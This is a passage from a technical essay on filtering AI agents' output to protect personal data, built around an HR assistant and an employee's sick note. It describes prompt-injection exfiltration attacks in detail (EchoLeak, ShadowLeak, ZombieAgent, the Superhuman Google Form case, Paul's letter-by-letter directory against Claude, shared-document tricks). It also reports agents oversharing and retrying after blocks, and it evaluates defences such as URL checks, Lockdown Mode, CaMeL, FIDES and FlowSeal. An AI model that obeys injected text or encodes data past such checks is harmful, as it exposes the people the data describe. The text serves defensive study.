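|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 1,009 | 9.5 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 1,010 | 10 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 109 | 9.5 | 8.7% | 0.5 |
| Two independent checks, each 95% and 1%, that must agree | 19 | 9.0 | 47% | 1.0 |

Perfect detection barely changes the result. Requiring two checks to agree helps a lot, but only if the checks make different mistakes. For example, two classifiers that both react to medical words would flag many of the same harmless emails about the company's health insurance.

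The harm from false alarms depends on what the filter does with flagged messages. If it blocks them, about 1,000 legitimate messages fail to arrive each month. If it asks a person to review them, and each alert takes two minutes to read, that person spends about 34 hours a month finding nine or ten leaks. Few people would read the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. A reviewer who approved 93% of flagged messages, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests, would release nearly nine of the leaks the filter had caught. AWS warns that people work around a filter that masks too much legitimate content.

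The 95% figure is also too high if the leaks are deliberate, because a company would normally test its filter on ordinary examples of sensitive data, and an attacker would avoid sending anything that looked like them.

### The case for an imperfect filter

Defenders of content inspection can accept all of this and still want the filter. In the example, it stops nine or ten out of ten leaks if someone handles the alerts properly. Some leaks also involve no attacker, like GPT-6 Astra's mistakes in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, and nobody disguises data they send by accident. If an assistant attaches the wrong spreadsheet, the staff numbers are in plain text and in their usual format, so a pattern or an exact match has a good chance of catching the leak.

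The filter makes an attacker's job harder. The injected text must now include instructions for encoding or splitting the data, and each extra step gives the model another chance to refuse or make a mistake. In *Silent Egress*, splitting the data into four pieces cut the rate of successful runs from 99% to 77%, even though the agent had almost no other protection. Glukhov and colleagues agree that trained filters can make attacks harder, and they recommend access controls to limit the damage when a filter fails. However, most of the extra work is in designing the attack. Once an injection that includes the encoding step works, the attacker can send it to a thousand companies without further effort.

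A blocked message is also a warning. AWS recommends logging every filter decision and raising an alarm when detections increase, because an agent that keeps producing sensitive output may be following someone else's instructions. This matters most when the first attempt is crude, because an agent that receives only an error message may rewrite the data until something gets through. The ShadowLeak and Reprompt prompts both told the agent to try again after a failure. If the filter catches Maria Keller's diagnosis in an email to an applicant, the company should suspend the assistant's session until someone has read the application, instead of returning the draft for another try.

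## Filtering by destination and by the data's origin

An attacker can encode Maria Keller's diagnosis, paraphrase it or signal it through a choice between Tuesday and Thursday, but this doesn't change where the message is going or which records the assistant read before writing it. A filter that checks either the destination or those records can therefore work without recognising anything sensitive in the text.

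### Lists of permitted destinations

An allowlist names the only destinations an agent may contact. Ordinary software enforces the list, so it makes no difference how persuasive an injected instruction is. In *Silent Egress*, a domain allowlist stopped every leak, although the agent tried to send the key each time.

The attacker in that experiment could not collect data through a permitted domain, but real attackers often can, because companies tend to permit large shared services. Willison describes a case from January 2026 involving Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, injected instructions in one email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including medical and legal messages, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. Google Forms saves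 answers included in a web address, so a request for an "image" could submit the form.

The default list of permitted sites in Google's programming tool Antigravity included webhook.site, a service that lets anyone create an address and watch the requests that arrive there. Luz's Claudy Day attack also relied on an approved service where the attacker had an account.

A link can also start on a permitted domain and immediately redirect the request elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as one reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Software can check every address along the way, but that would not have stopped EchoLeak, where Microsoft's own server fetched the attacker's address without the request passing through the browser.

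OpenAI's other reason is that people visit far more websites than any list can hold. A strict list produces frequent warnings, and users learn to click through them. These problems matter less for an agent with a narrow job. If the HR officer's assistant only needs the recruitment site and the company calendar, someone can check both services carefully, including whether outsiders can have accounts there.

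### Addresses that are already public

In a system it described in January 2026, OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the domain. A crawler, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts, explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can load an address automatically if the crawler has already recorded it. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

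This rule would stop EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, because adding private data to an address creates a new address that no crawler could have seen. It would also block many leaks through redirects and shared services. For example, a Google Form address ending in Maria Keller's diagnosis is not public, even though Google's domain is familiar.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data "through the URL itself". It does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of injected instructions. The guarantee also covers only what a URL contains, so an agent can still reveal information by choosing between URLs that contain nothing private.

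ZombieAgent worked this way, with one address for each letter and digit. Its newly created addresses would fail OpenAI's check, but an attacker could publish a set in advance and wait for the crawler to find it. OpenAI's technical paper on the check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this attack, according to the Embrace The Red blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. According to the post, the owner of a large website probably already has the 36 indexed pages needed to cover the alphabet and the digits, and could use thousands.

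An attacker with thousands of pages may not need a code. Suppose the applicant runs a health website with an indexed page on each of 1,000 illnesses, and injects an instruction for the assistant to read about whatever condition the employee's sick note mentions. If the assistant opens the page on depression, that one ordinary-looking visit reveals which of the 1,000 illnesses the note mentions, or about 10 bits of information. The applicant would still have to distinguish this visit from other traffic, but that is easy on a site nobody else reads.

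Embrace The Red suggests stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or caching the page so that a second visit doesn't reach the attacker's server. This would disrupt a simple letter code, since spelling "asthma" requires visiting the page for "a" twice. It would not slow an efficient code much. With 37 addresses and no repeats, the first visit is a choice among 37, the second among 36, and so on. Eleven visits can carry about 55 bits, still enough for a 16-digit card number.

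If the attacker cannot tell what order the visits came in, they learn only which pages the agent opened. With 37 pages, that is at most 37 bits, too few for the card number. But there are 510,416 ways to choose five or fewer of the 37 pages, enough to identify one of 500 employees and that person's diagnosis from a list of 1,000. A model might struggle to apply such a code accurately, but an agent that can run programs could use one to do the encoding.

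Anthropic uses a related rule for Claude's browsing tool, but an attack has already defeated one version of it. That version let the tool open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or it appeared on a page Claude had already opened. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited the last of these permissions in July. Paul built a website that appeared to require AI assistants to identify their user through an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. Each page had links for the next letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following them. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. The site showed the directory only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for anyone else to notice.

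Anthropic responded by preventing the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. OpenAI's rule would probably also have blocked Paul's original site, because the crawler is unlikely to have indexed every combination of letters. Under either rule, the agent can still choose among the addresses that are allowed.

Users' own messages may also create a gap in this filtering. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT appears to treat any address in a user's message as safe for that chat. If so, a user who pastes in a suspicious email and asks what it means may approve every link in it.

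The check still helps a great deal because the attacker can no longer add a whole document to an address and receive it in one request. But it works only where developers apply it, and Embrace The Red found that ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of the check.

### Lockdown Mode

Someone who cannot accept even a few leaked bits can stop the agent from contacting outside websites at all. OpenAI offers this as Lockdown Mode, which it announced on 13 February 2026 for business, education and healthcare plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). In June it began extending the mode to personal accounts.

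In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses stored copies of web pages. It may still choose the page on depression, but the request stays inside OpenAI's network, so the website's owner learns nothing. The mode also turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and prevents users from giving code written in the Canvas editor access to the internet.

| Way out | Earlier attack that used it | In Lockdown Mode |
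|---|---|---|
| An image in the answer | EchoLeak, on Copilot | ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers |
| A page opened during research | ShadowLeak | Deep Research is off |
| A choice among fixed addresses | ZombieAgent | The agent reads stored copies, so the attacker's server receives no visit |
| An entry written in another app | The calendar attack on Gemini | Personal accounts block writing that conflicts with the mode's protections; on managed accounts, the administrator decides |

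The last row is the weakest. In a managed workspace, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off connected apps. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. It describes reading from trusted apps as less risky, but warns that this gives the agent sensitive data that an attacker may try to steal. The mode does not affect memory, file uploads, conversation sharing, or the internet access of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

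If the HR officer followed this advice, her assistant could read applications but not answer them, because the applicant sees every reply. She could still copy its drafts into her mail program herself. She would also lose live web pages, so a search for train times might return an old timetable. OpenAI says that most users do not need the setting, and it lets personal users switch it off for a single chat. That is convenient, but someone who switches it off because it blocks a task may well do so when the chat already contains private data.

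Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could also mislead. He added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI more or less agrees, since it describes the mode as stricter protection for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode will stop all data from leaving.

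### Labels that follow the data

Destination rules cannot help when the attacker is someone the user wants to contact. The officer has to write to the applicant, so the applicant's address must be on any list of permitted recipients. Whether a reply is acceptable depends on what data the assistant used to write it.

Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data, carrying them through every step of processing and checking them before release. Denning (1976) gave the method its mathematical form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Most access controls of the time restricted who could open a file but not where its contents went afterwards. Denning separated the right to access information from the right to pass it on. The HR officer's assistant is allowed to read the sick note, and the attack works because nothing limits where the assistant can send it.

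In Denning's model, every file, variable or user has a security class, which is its label. Two classes combine into a third, written A ⊕ B, which applies to anything computed from both. A flow rule, written A → B, specifies which classes may pass information to which others. If a program computes a value from a₁ to aₙ and sends it to b, the transfer is secure only if

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

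Denning showed that, under modest assumptions, the classes form a lattice. Any two classes therefore have a single least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both, and that class is the correct label for information that combines them. In one example, a database holds medical, financial and criminal records. Medical information may go only to places marked for medical information, and a report combining medical and financial records may go only to places marked for both.

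For an agent that sends messages, the label on a piece of data can be a list of the people who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels. When the agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. The agent may send a message only if every recipient is on the message's list.

| Item | Permitted readers | May it go to the applicant? |
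|---|---|---|
| The sick note | Maria Keller, the HR officer | No |
| The application | The applicant, the HR officer, the hiring manager | Yes |
| Free interview times | The applicant, the HR officer, the hiring manager | Yes |
| A reply based on the application and the interview times | The applicant, the HR officer, the hiring manager | Yes |
| A reply based on those and the sick note | The HR officer | No |

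In the last row, the wording of the reply doesn't matter. Suppose the assistant reads the sick note and then writes to the applicant, "Could you come in on Tuesday?" Nobody can reliably trace which parts of the context window influenced a model's answer, so the basic version of this method gives the answer the combined label of everything in the window. The sick note is in the window and the applicant is not on the note's list, so the software refuses to send the email.

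A leak can still occur through a choice between items that are not confidential. Denning called this an implicit flow. Suppose b is not zero and a program runs "if a = 0, set b to 0". Anyone who then sees that b is still not zero knows that a was not zero, although the program never copied a. The company might have two standard letters that anyone may read, one offering Tuesday and the other Thursday. If the assistant opens the sick note and then picks a letter, a check on the letter's label alone would approve either one, even though the choice could reveal something about the note.

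Denning's full rule also checks the information that a choice depends on. Costa and colleagues deliberately use a weaker rule, and acknowledge that someone who sees an agent's actions may learn a limited amount from its decisions. To prevent this completely, they would have to forbid nearly every action an outsider could observe once the agent had read anything confidential.

Denning noticed another problem with blocking illegal transfers while a program runs. The program could use a secret value to decide whether to attempt an illegal transfer, and its owner could learn the value from the log of blocked operations.

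### Deciding to release something

A company cannot work if labels can never be overridden. The hiring manager may need to know that Maria Keller is away from 3 to 28 March, but those dates come from the sick note and inherit its label. Someone with the authority must approve releasing the dates without the diagnosis. This is called declassification, which means deliberately releasing labelled data to a recipient who could not otherwise receive it. Denning's paper does not include declassification, but later systems depend on it.

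Costa and colleagues let an agent release very small answers. A separate model with no tools reads the protected text and can return only a fixed kind of answer, such as yes or no, or one option from a short list. Each answer keeps a label recording how much information it can carry, and a company can write a rule that allows some small answers out. They reason that one bit is of little use for delivering an injected instruction or stealing a document.

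But a one-bit answer can disclose an illness. "Is she away on 12 March?" and "Does the note mention depression?" both have one-bit answers, and only the first belongs in an email to the hiring manager. A rule based on the size of the answer cannot distinguish them, so a person would have to approve the question.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Three recent designs apply these ideas to agents and differ mainly in what they let the model decide. The strictest is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. One model plans the steps from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. A second model, which has no tools, reads the content and returns the results the plan needs. Separate policy checks control which data each step may use.

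CaMeL's policy checks are essential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that without them, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. In two other trials, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that would carry out whatever the file said, which returned control to the attacker. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

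Two other papers measured that loss on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks, such as banking and travel planning, with injections planted in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and also found no successful attacks. CaMeL completed about 30% of tasks in that test, less than half as many as the undefended agent. Both papers promote competing designs, and SecureClaw had to adapt CaMeL's released code for its test, so another configuration might do better. Still, the low completion rate is hard to dismiss because two separate measurements put it at about 30%.

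FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, is designed to restrict the agent less. It hides data from the planning model only when reading it would give the conversation a more restrictive label. The planning model then sees a placeholder and can pass the data on without reading it. If a user asks the agent to summarize three emails in a chat message, the planning model can have an isolated model write the summary and then send it unread. An instruction hidden in one of the emails might spoil the summary, but it cannot make the agent send a different message to someone else.

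FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. Before an action with real consequences, ordinary code checks that only trusted data influenced the decision. If the action sends information out, the code can also check that every recipient is allowed to read it. This recipient check would stop the sick note from reaching the applicant, although it cannot stop the applicant's hidden text from misleading the assistant.

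With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues report that it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The same security rules presumably blocked the basic agent more often. When the researchers turned the rules off for both agents, FIDES's extra mechanisms reduced usefulness by only 6.3%.

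Later tests were less favourable. *APPA* (2026), which presents another competing system, retested FIDES in July on a set of attacks against agents. In the "chaos" setting, one version of FIDES completed 35.8% to 45.0% of tasks without a successful attack, depending on the model, while APPA completed 69.2% to 76.7%. Attacks on the two versions of FIDES succeeded 5.0% to 30.8% of the time. FIDES can enforce only the rules someone has written for it, and *APPA* notes that its findings apply to the configurations it tested, so they do not contradict the original result. But a company using FIDES would also have to write its own rules, and its first attempt might look more like APPA's configuration than Microsoft's.

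The designs also differ in token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reported an overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES. CaMeL plans once, whereas FIDES calls its planning model with the full history at every step.

### Leaks without an injection

CaMeL and FIDES were designed mainly to defend against injected instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies a different attacker, who corresponds with the agent and makes requests that look like ordinary work. In the paper's running example, Mark's ex-wife Emily wants his mental health diagnosis, which Jane's agent can access.

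The researchers first tested agents that relied on written privacy instructions. One set of instructions told the agent to verify who was asking and obtain the data subject's consent before answering any request for information. It worked well against lies and impersonation, but only if the model recognised that it was dealing with a request for information. The researchers devised three attacks to prevent this:

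- Emily shares a document with a blank section for Jane's professional notes. The agent fills it in, and the notes include Mark's condition.
- Emily shares a list of true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the incorrect ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries it leaves are the true ones.
- Emily sends an email asking for nothing but the word "completed" in reply. A separate shared page tells the agent to write the details there.

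The first attack obtained 52.2% of the sensitive items, the second 75.6% and the third 43.8%. None of them used a hidden instruction or a disguised address. The second attack is especially hard for a content scanner to catch, because the confidential text was on Emily's page before the agent interacted with it.

FlowSeal, a defence by Shim and colleagues, starts from a store of protected records, each marked with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. Software outside the agent logs which records the agent reads and intercepts every attempt to write or share something, however the agent interprets its task. FlowSeal allows transfers to trusted recipients and rejects those to blocked ones. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model checks the proposed text against the relevant records to judge whether it reveals, confirms or otherwise derives from any of them. This model never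 receives Emily's messages, so her cover story cannot influence it directly.

With FlowSeal, leakage fell to 0.5% for the first attack, 2.3% for the second and 2.2% for the third. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the most useful of the other defences. These figures understate FlowSeal's advantage because they compare it with different defences. The defence that leaked 52.2% completed only 44.7% of harmless tasks, while the one that completed 75.9% leaked 31.8% under the same attack. No other defence was both as safe and as useful as FlowSeal. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leakage from the deletion attack to zero, compared with 34.7% under a defence that used a model to advise the agent.

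FlowSeal did much worse in another test, where the data subject was willing to consent and the agent was supposed to release the record. FlowSeal's agent released it only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences tested. It often failed to ask for consent. A company that tested FlowSeal only on harmless tasks would miss this.

The usefulness figure also depends heavily on the separate model. When the researchers made it reject everything, the agent completed no harmless tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the data subjects ignored requests for consent. When they made it approve everything, the agent completed 79.4% of tasks but leaked 24.9% of sensitive items. The labels only determine when the separate model has to make a judgement. Shim and colleagues' proof that protected data cannot reach an unauthorised recipient therefore has an exception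 for cases where the model wrongly approves a message. They identify paraphrase as its main weakness.

They call the model's judgement declassification, although it is closer to correcting a label that is too broad. The model is supposed to approve only messages that contain nothing from the protected records. The data subject decides whether to release a record when they receive a request for it.

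Prompt injection is outside FlowSeal's threat model, so none of these results show how it would handle the applicant's hidden text. Shim and colleagues say that an injection could make an agent give out data without invoking the defence. This is a little surprising, because FlowSeal intercepts write and share requests even from a confused agent, so it should at least catch an injected agent that uses those tools. Data sent through a web request or an image in an answer might escape it. An injected agent could also add text to the proposed message telling the separate model to answer "safe". The researchers would need to test both attacks.

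Shim and colleagues also say that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model, but Costa and colleagues describe its enforcement as a check in ordinary code before each tool call. The more important difference between FIDES and FlowSeal is how they handle a label that forbids a transfer. FIDES applies the label unless someone has written an exception, while FlowSeal uses a model to judge whether the label is too strict in that case.

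| Design | Who tested it | Security result | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | SecureClaw | 0 of 629 injections succeeded | 29 of 97 tasks; 59 for SecureClaw |
| FIDES | Its developers | No injections succeeded with suitable rules | 6.3% below a basic agent, with the rules off |
| FIDES, two versions | APPA | 5.0% to 30.8% of attacks succeeded | 35.8% to 45.0% of tasks completed without a successful attack, for one version |
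| FlowSeal | Its developers | 0.5% of sensitive items leaked in the shared-document attack | 72.4% of harmless tasks; 32.7% of authorised releases |

The rows use different tasks, models and attackers, so the table cannot rank the designs.

### What the labels cost

Users of early systems of this kind would probably complain first that the labels spread. Once the HR officer's assistant has read the sick note, everything it writes in that conversation carries the note's label, including a reply to an applicant about parking. The officer can start a new session, or the system can hide the note behind a placeholder as FIDES does, but neither helps with a task that needs the note and the reply together.

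*SPA* (2026) gives an unusually clear measurement of how much information-flow checks reduce an agent's usefulness. Its agent makes a plan before reading any data, as CaMeL does, and the researchers ran it on AgentDojo with and without the checks. Usefulness fell from 53.0% to 29.0% with the checks on, and the checks stopped about 53% of trials before the agent could act. The security benefit was small because only four attacks had succeeded without the checks, while none succeeded in 949 runs with them.

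Stopping four attacks doesn't seem worth losing 24 percentage points of usefulness, at least for a model and a test like these. However, most of the stopped trials failed a check on trust, typically because the agent tried to use something it had read from an untrusted source in an important action. Often the user wants the agent to do that, for example when an invoice contains the account number to pay. A company that mainly wanted to protect employees' records could enforce only the rule about who may read what. It would stop fewer attacks of other kinds, such as false payments, but it might lose much less usefulness. None of these studies measured that option separately, although it is the one most relevant to the sick note.

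Someone also has to assign the labels. FlowSeal can take many of them from existing information, such as an email's sender or a document's list of permitted users. This would work well for the sick note, which Maria Keller sent only to HR, but it works badly where existing permissions are careless. If a manager mentions her illness in an email to twenty colleagues, or HR saves the note in a folder that all staff can open, the label will permit all of those people to read it. Existing permissions are also an imperfect guide to who should receive information. For example, the label on the manager's email may exclude Keller, even though the email discusses her illness.

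Exceptions need approval, and people often approve requests without reading them. Costa and colleagues criticise other defences for relying on confirmation prompts, and an information-flow system that blocks half of an agent's work would create many of them. FlowSeal asks for approval only when a protected record is involved, and it asks the data subject instead of a busy user. Maria Keller might receive one such request in a year, and she would have every reason to read it because it would be about her own diagnosis.

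## What makes output filtering a privacy control

An information-flow system can enforce a rule that only Maria Keller and the HR officer may see her sick note, but someone has to choose the rule. A security team would probably start from what the company would lose if the note leaked. Keller cares about who learns of her illness and what they might do with that knowledge, so a filter designed around the company's losses could work as intended without protecting her privacy.

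### Security controls and privacy controls

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defines security controls as safeguards that "protect the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of the system and its information" and manage information security risk. Roughly, confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the information, integrity means that nothing is changed improperly, and availability means that the right people can use the system when they need it.

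The same document defines privacy controls as the administrative, technical and physical safeguards an organisation uses "to ensure compliance with applicable privacy requirements and to manage privacy risks". NIST's online glossary entry *privacy control* gives almost the same wording for SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of controls, and a shorter version from NIST's Privacy Framework, in which the safeguards only have to "satisfy privacy requirements". The longer version is stricter, because a company can meet every written requirement and still leave its employees exposed to a risk that no requirement covers.

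NIST uses "privacy risks" to mean risks to individuals from the "processing" of their data, which covers everything from collection and use to disclosure and disposal. These risks can arise without an attacker or unauthorised access. If an HR system shows every employee's diagnosis to every manager, and the managers all have permission to see it, the system creates a privacy risk without having a security fault.

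Both definitions depend on a safeguard's purpose, so the same software can meet both. According to the glossary entry, an organisation may select one control for both security and privacy objectives, and its security and privacy programmes then have to collaborate.

Output filtering is a privacy control only when a company sets it up to limit harm to the people the data describe. A filter that a company installs to catch source code and passwords is a security control, even if it happens to block someone's diagnosis.

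### Output checks in NIST's catalogue

NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), addresses human errors and privacy risks as well as hostile attacks. NIST groups its controls into baselines, which are starting sets that an organisation adjusts. Three security baselines cover systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and one privacy baseline applies at every impact level.

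| Control | What it covers | Security baselines | Privacy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information output filtering (SI-15) | Unexpected content in a program's output | None | No |
| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | Where information may move within and between systems | Moderate and high | No |
| Boundary protection (SC-7) | Communications at the edge of a system | All three | No |
| Boundary protection: prevent exfiltration (SC-7(10)) | Unauthorised transfers out of a system | None | No |
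| Boundary protection: personally identifiable information (SC-7(24)) | Rules for handling personal data at a boundary | None | Yes |

NIST's control for "information output filtering", SI-15, shares little except its name with the checks an agent needs. NIST does not treat SI-15 as a privacy control, but that does not mean an agent's checks can't be one.

SC-7(24) is a much closer match. Cloudaware's *SC-7(24) Boundary Protection* reproduces the control's text, which requires an organisation to apply its own processing rules to items of personal data and monitor for permitted processing at the system's external interfaces and "key internal boundaries". The organisation must also document each exception and remove those it can no longer support. Disclosure counts as processing, so a check on whether the HR assistant may send a diagnosis to a particular recipient fits the control well. Because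 the control includes internal boundaries, it could also cover an email to Keller's manager, which never leaves the company.

NIST says that controls found only in the privacy baseline generally do not help manage losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. That seems too strong for SC-7(24), which could stop stolen data from leaving. Still, NIST's explanation suggests that it wrote these boundary rules for a purpose other than preventing theft. An organisation also cannot adopt SC-7(24) without the basic boundary control, SC-7, which its security team may already run, so the security and privacy programmes have to agree on how to divide responsibility.

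The baselines alone are weak evidence either way. NIST acknowledges that the privacy baseline omits some controls that address privacy risk, and tells organisations to add them where a risk assessment shows a need. No baseline includes the control named "prevent exfiltration", though exfiltration is clearly a security problem. The baselines also date from 2020, before companies had agents like the HR officer's. In August 2025 NIST added three items to the catalogue and revised a fourth, but none of them appears in the table.

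### The argument from the agent's position

NIST's definitions allow for a privacy control at the point of release, but they do not show that an agent needs one. The case for that has four premises:

1. The agent has permission to read the data, so access rules cannot separate a proper disclosure from an improper one.
2. The data, the recipient and the purpose first come together when the agent is about to release something.
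3. The harm from an improper release falls on data subjects, many of whom never used the agent.
4. The same release can happen without an attacker.

If these premises are true, an agent that handles personal data needs a check that applies privacy criteria at the moment of release. This conclusion does not apply to every agent. A programming agent that sees only source code may need a strict output filter, but that filter would be purely a security control.

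The first premise rests on Denning's distinction between the right to read information and the right to pass it on. An ordinary access rule lets the HR assistant read the same information whether it is about to write to a doctor or to an applicant.

Lahjouji and Colaco describe purpose-based access control, which compares the reason for a request with the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. It could stop the assistant from opening the sick note while summarising job applications. It would help less if the officer had asked the assistant to arrange Keller's return to work, because the assistant would then have a good reason to open the note and could still send the diagnosis to her manager. Better access rules therefore weaken the first premise without removing it, because some tasks require the data.

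The claim about timing is correct for the data and the recipient. When the assistant opens the note, it may not yet have chosen whom to write to, but by the time it calls the email tool, the text and the address are fixed. The purpose is harder to determine because email tools have fields for a recipient, a subject and a message, but none for the reason. The system must either carry the purpose forward from the officer's request or infer it, and an injected instruction could supply a false purpose.

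Lahjouji and Colaco would object to relying so heavily on one moment, because they regard an agent's privacy as a property of the whole execution. In their survey, only information-flow control addressed both leaks that arise from combining data and leaks that build up by inference across sessions. This is a decisive objection to filtering only the final answer. It is a weaker objection to checking every outbound effect, but that check needs a record of earlier releases, because a third harmless-looking message about an employee may reveal private information when combined with the first two.

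If the applicant learns that Keller has depression, the harm falls on Keller. The company's systems still work and its competitors have gained nothing. Unlike a leaked password, which the company could replace in minutes, Keller's medical history cannot be replaced. She also had no say in whether HR used an agent.

Security teams do consider such people. Under NIST guidance, harm to individuals is one of the impacts that determine a system's security baseline, and the security and privacy programmes share responsibility for harm that arises from security risks. But the whole system receives a single impact level, and knowing that the HR mailbox is high-impact does not help anyone decide whether a particular email should go to a particular manager.

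### Oversharing without an attacker

Researchers call it "oversharing" when an agent discloses more than its task requires without anyone trying to extract information. Shim and colleagues review this work. In early tests, researchers asked language models whether sharing a secret would be acceptable in a given situation. A later benchmark, PrivacyLens, tested what models did in the middle of tasks with tools. Models did not always follow privacy norms that they could identify when asked. A model might, for example, answer that a colleague's illness is private and then mention it in an email explaining why a project is late. Instructions to protect privacy reduced such disclosures, but even the leading models of the time made some.

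Later benchmarks tested for oversharing in other settings. AgentDAM has agents carry out tasks on websites and measures data minimisation, meaning whether they use only the personal data the task needs. PrivacyLens-Live replaces written scenarios with live runs, in which agents use real tool connections and communicate with each other. CIMemories tests assistants that remember facts about their users, since a fact that is appropriate for one task may be inappropriate for the next.

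SPILLAGE, another of these studies, found that agents also disclose information through clicks, scrolling and navigation. If the HR assistant had looked for a suitable clinic by selecting "depression" from a menu on a public website, it would have revealed to the site's owner that it was looking for depression care. A filter that checks only messages would miss this.

The closest evidence for a current model comes from OpenAI's simulated workplaces, where GPT-6 Astra misdirected data. Those tests measured a slightly different mistake, which is sending a file to the wrong person rather than telling the right person too much. There is good evidence that agents leak data without an attacker, but much less evidence about how often they do so in normal use.

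Even a low rate of improper disclosures without an injection matters for the design of the filter. An injection detector has nothing to detect in these cases, and a list of known malicious addresses doesn't help when the recipient is a colleague. The filter has to examine the disclosure itself to recognise that it is improper.

### The Copilot label fault

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that a rule about data use can fail while every permission stays in place. On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled "Confidential", although their data loss prevention (DLP) rules should have prevented this.

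Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes service advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, in which Microsoft attributes the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February.

After the fix arrived, the article's writer tested the rule with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it could find a reference to the project but could not disclose the content. The writer notes that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder before release.

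Several headlines said that the fault had exposed confidential emails, which suggests that unauthorized people saw them. Microsoft denied this in a statement to ITPro, quoted in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, saying that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls had remained intact. The user had written the emails. By Microsoft's account, the fault should not count as an example of a data leak.

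It is better evidence for the premise about access. The customers wanted to keep certain emails out of an AI system even when the person using it was entitled to read them. Permission settings could not do this, so the customers used a separate rule. When that rule failed, the access controls did not block the emails because the user was allowed to read them.

The fault also affected people other than the user. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could read entire threads in these folders, including incoming messages. If so, it processed the words of people who may never have used Copilot. They would have come to little harm if the user only read a summary, but could have come to more if the user pasted it into a report, where it might no longer carry the original label.

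Microsoft's rule was meant to keep labelled items out of Copilot's input. A second check, on Copilot's output, might have caught the mistake, provided it did not depend on the same faulty code.

### Contextual integrity and the sick note

Output filtering needs privacy criteria. The most widely used account of these is contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s. She rejected the division of information into public and secret, because people share private information with doctors, banks and friends, and object when it moves in a way that breaks the expectations under which they shared it.

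The theory describes a flow of information by five parameters: the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, for example in confidence, with the subject's consent or because a law requires it. A flow respects privacy when all five parameters fit the norms of the setting the information came from, so changing any one of them can make the flow improper.

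Suppose the HR assistant prepares three emails, each containing Keller's diagnosis and the dates of her absence. The data subject, the sender and the information are the same in all three. The recipients are a doctor who advises the company on whether employees are fit for work, Keller's manager, and the applicant.

| Recipient | Transmission principle | Does the flow fit the norms? |
|---|---|---|
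| Occupational doctor | In confidence, for an assessment that Keller has agreed to | Yes |
| Manager | To plan cover for her work; Keller has not agreed to share the diagnosis | Only the dates |
| Applicant | None that Keller or HR would recognise | No |

These answers depend on details that do not appear in the emails. If Keller had not agreed to see the doctor, the first email could be improper too. If she had asked HR to explain her illness to her manager so she could have lighter duties, the second would be fine as it stands.

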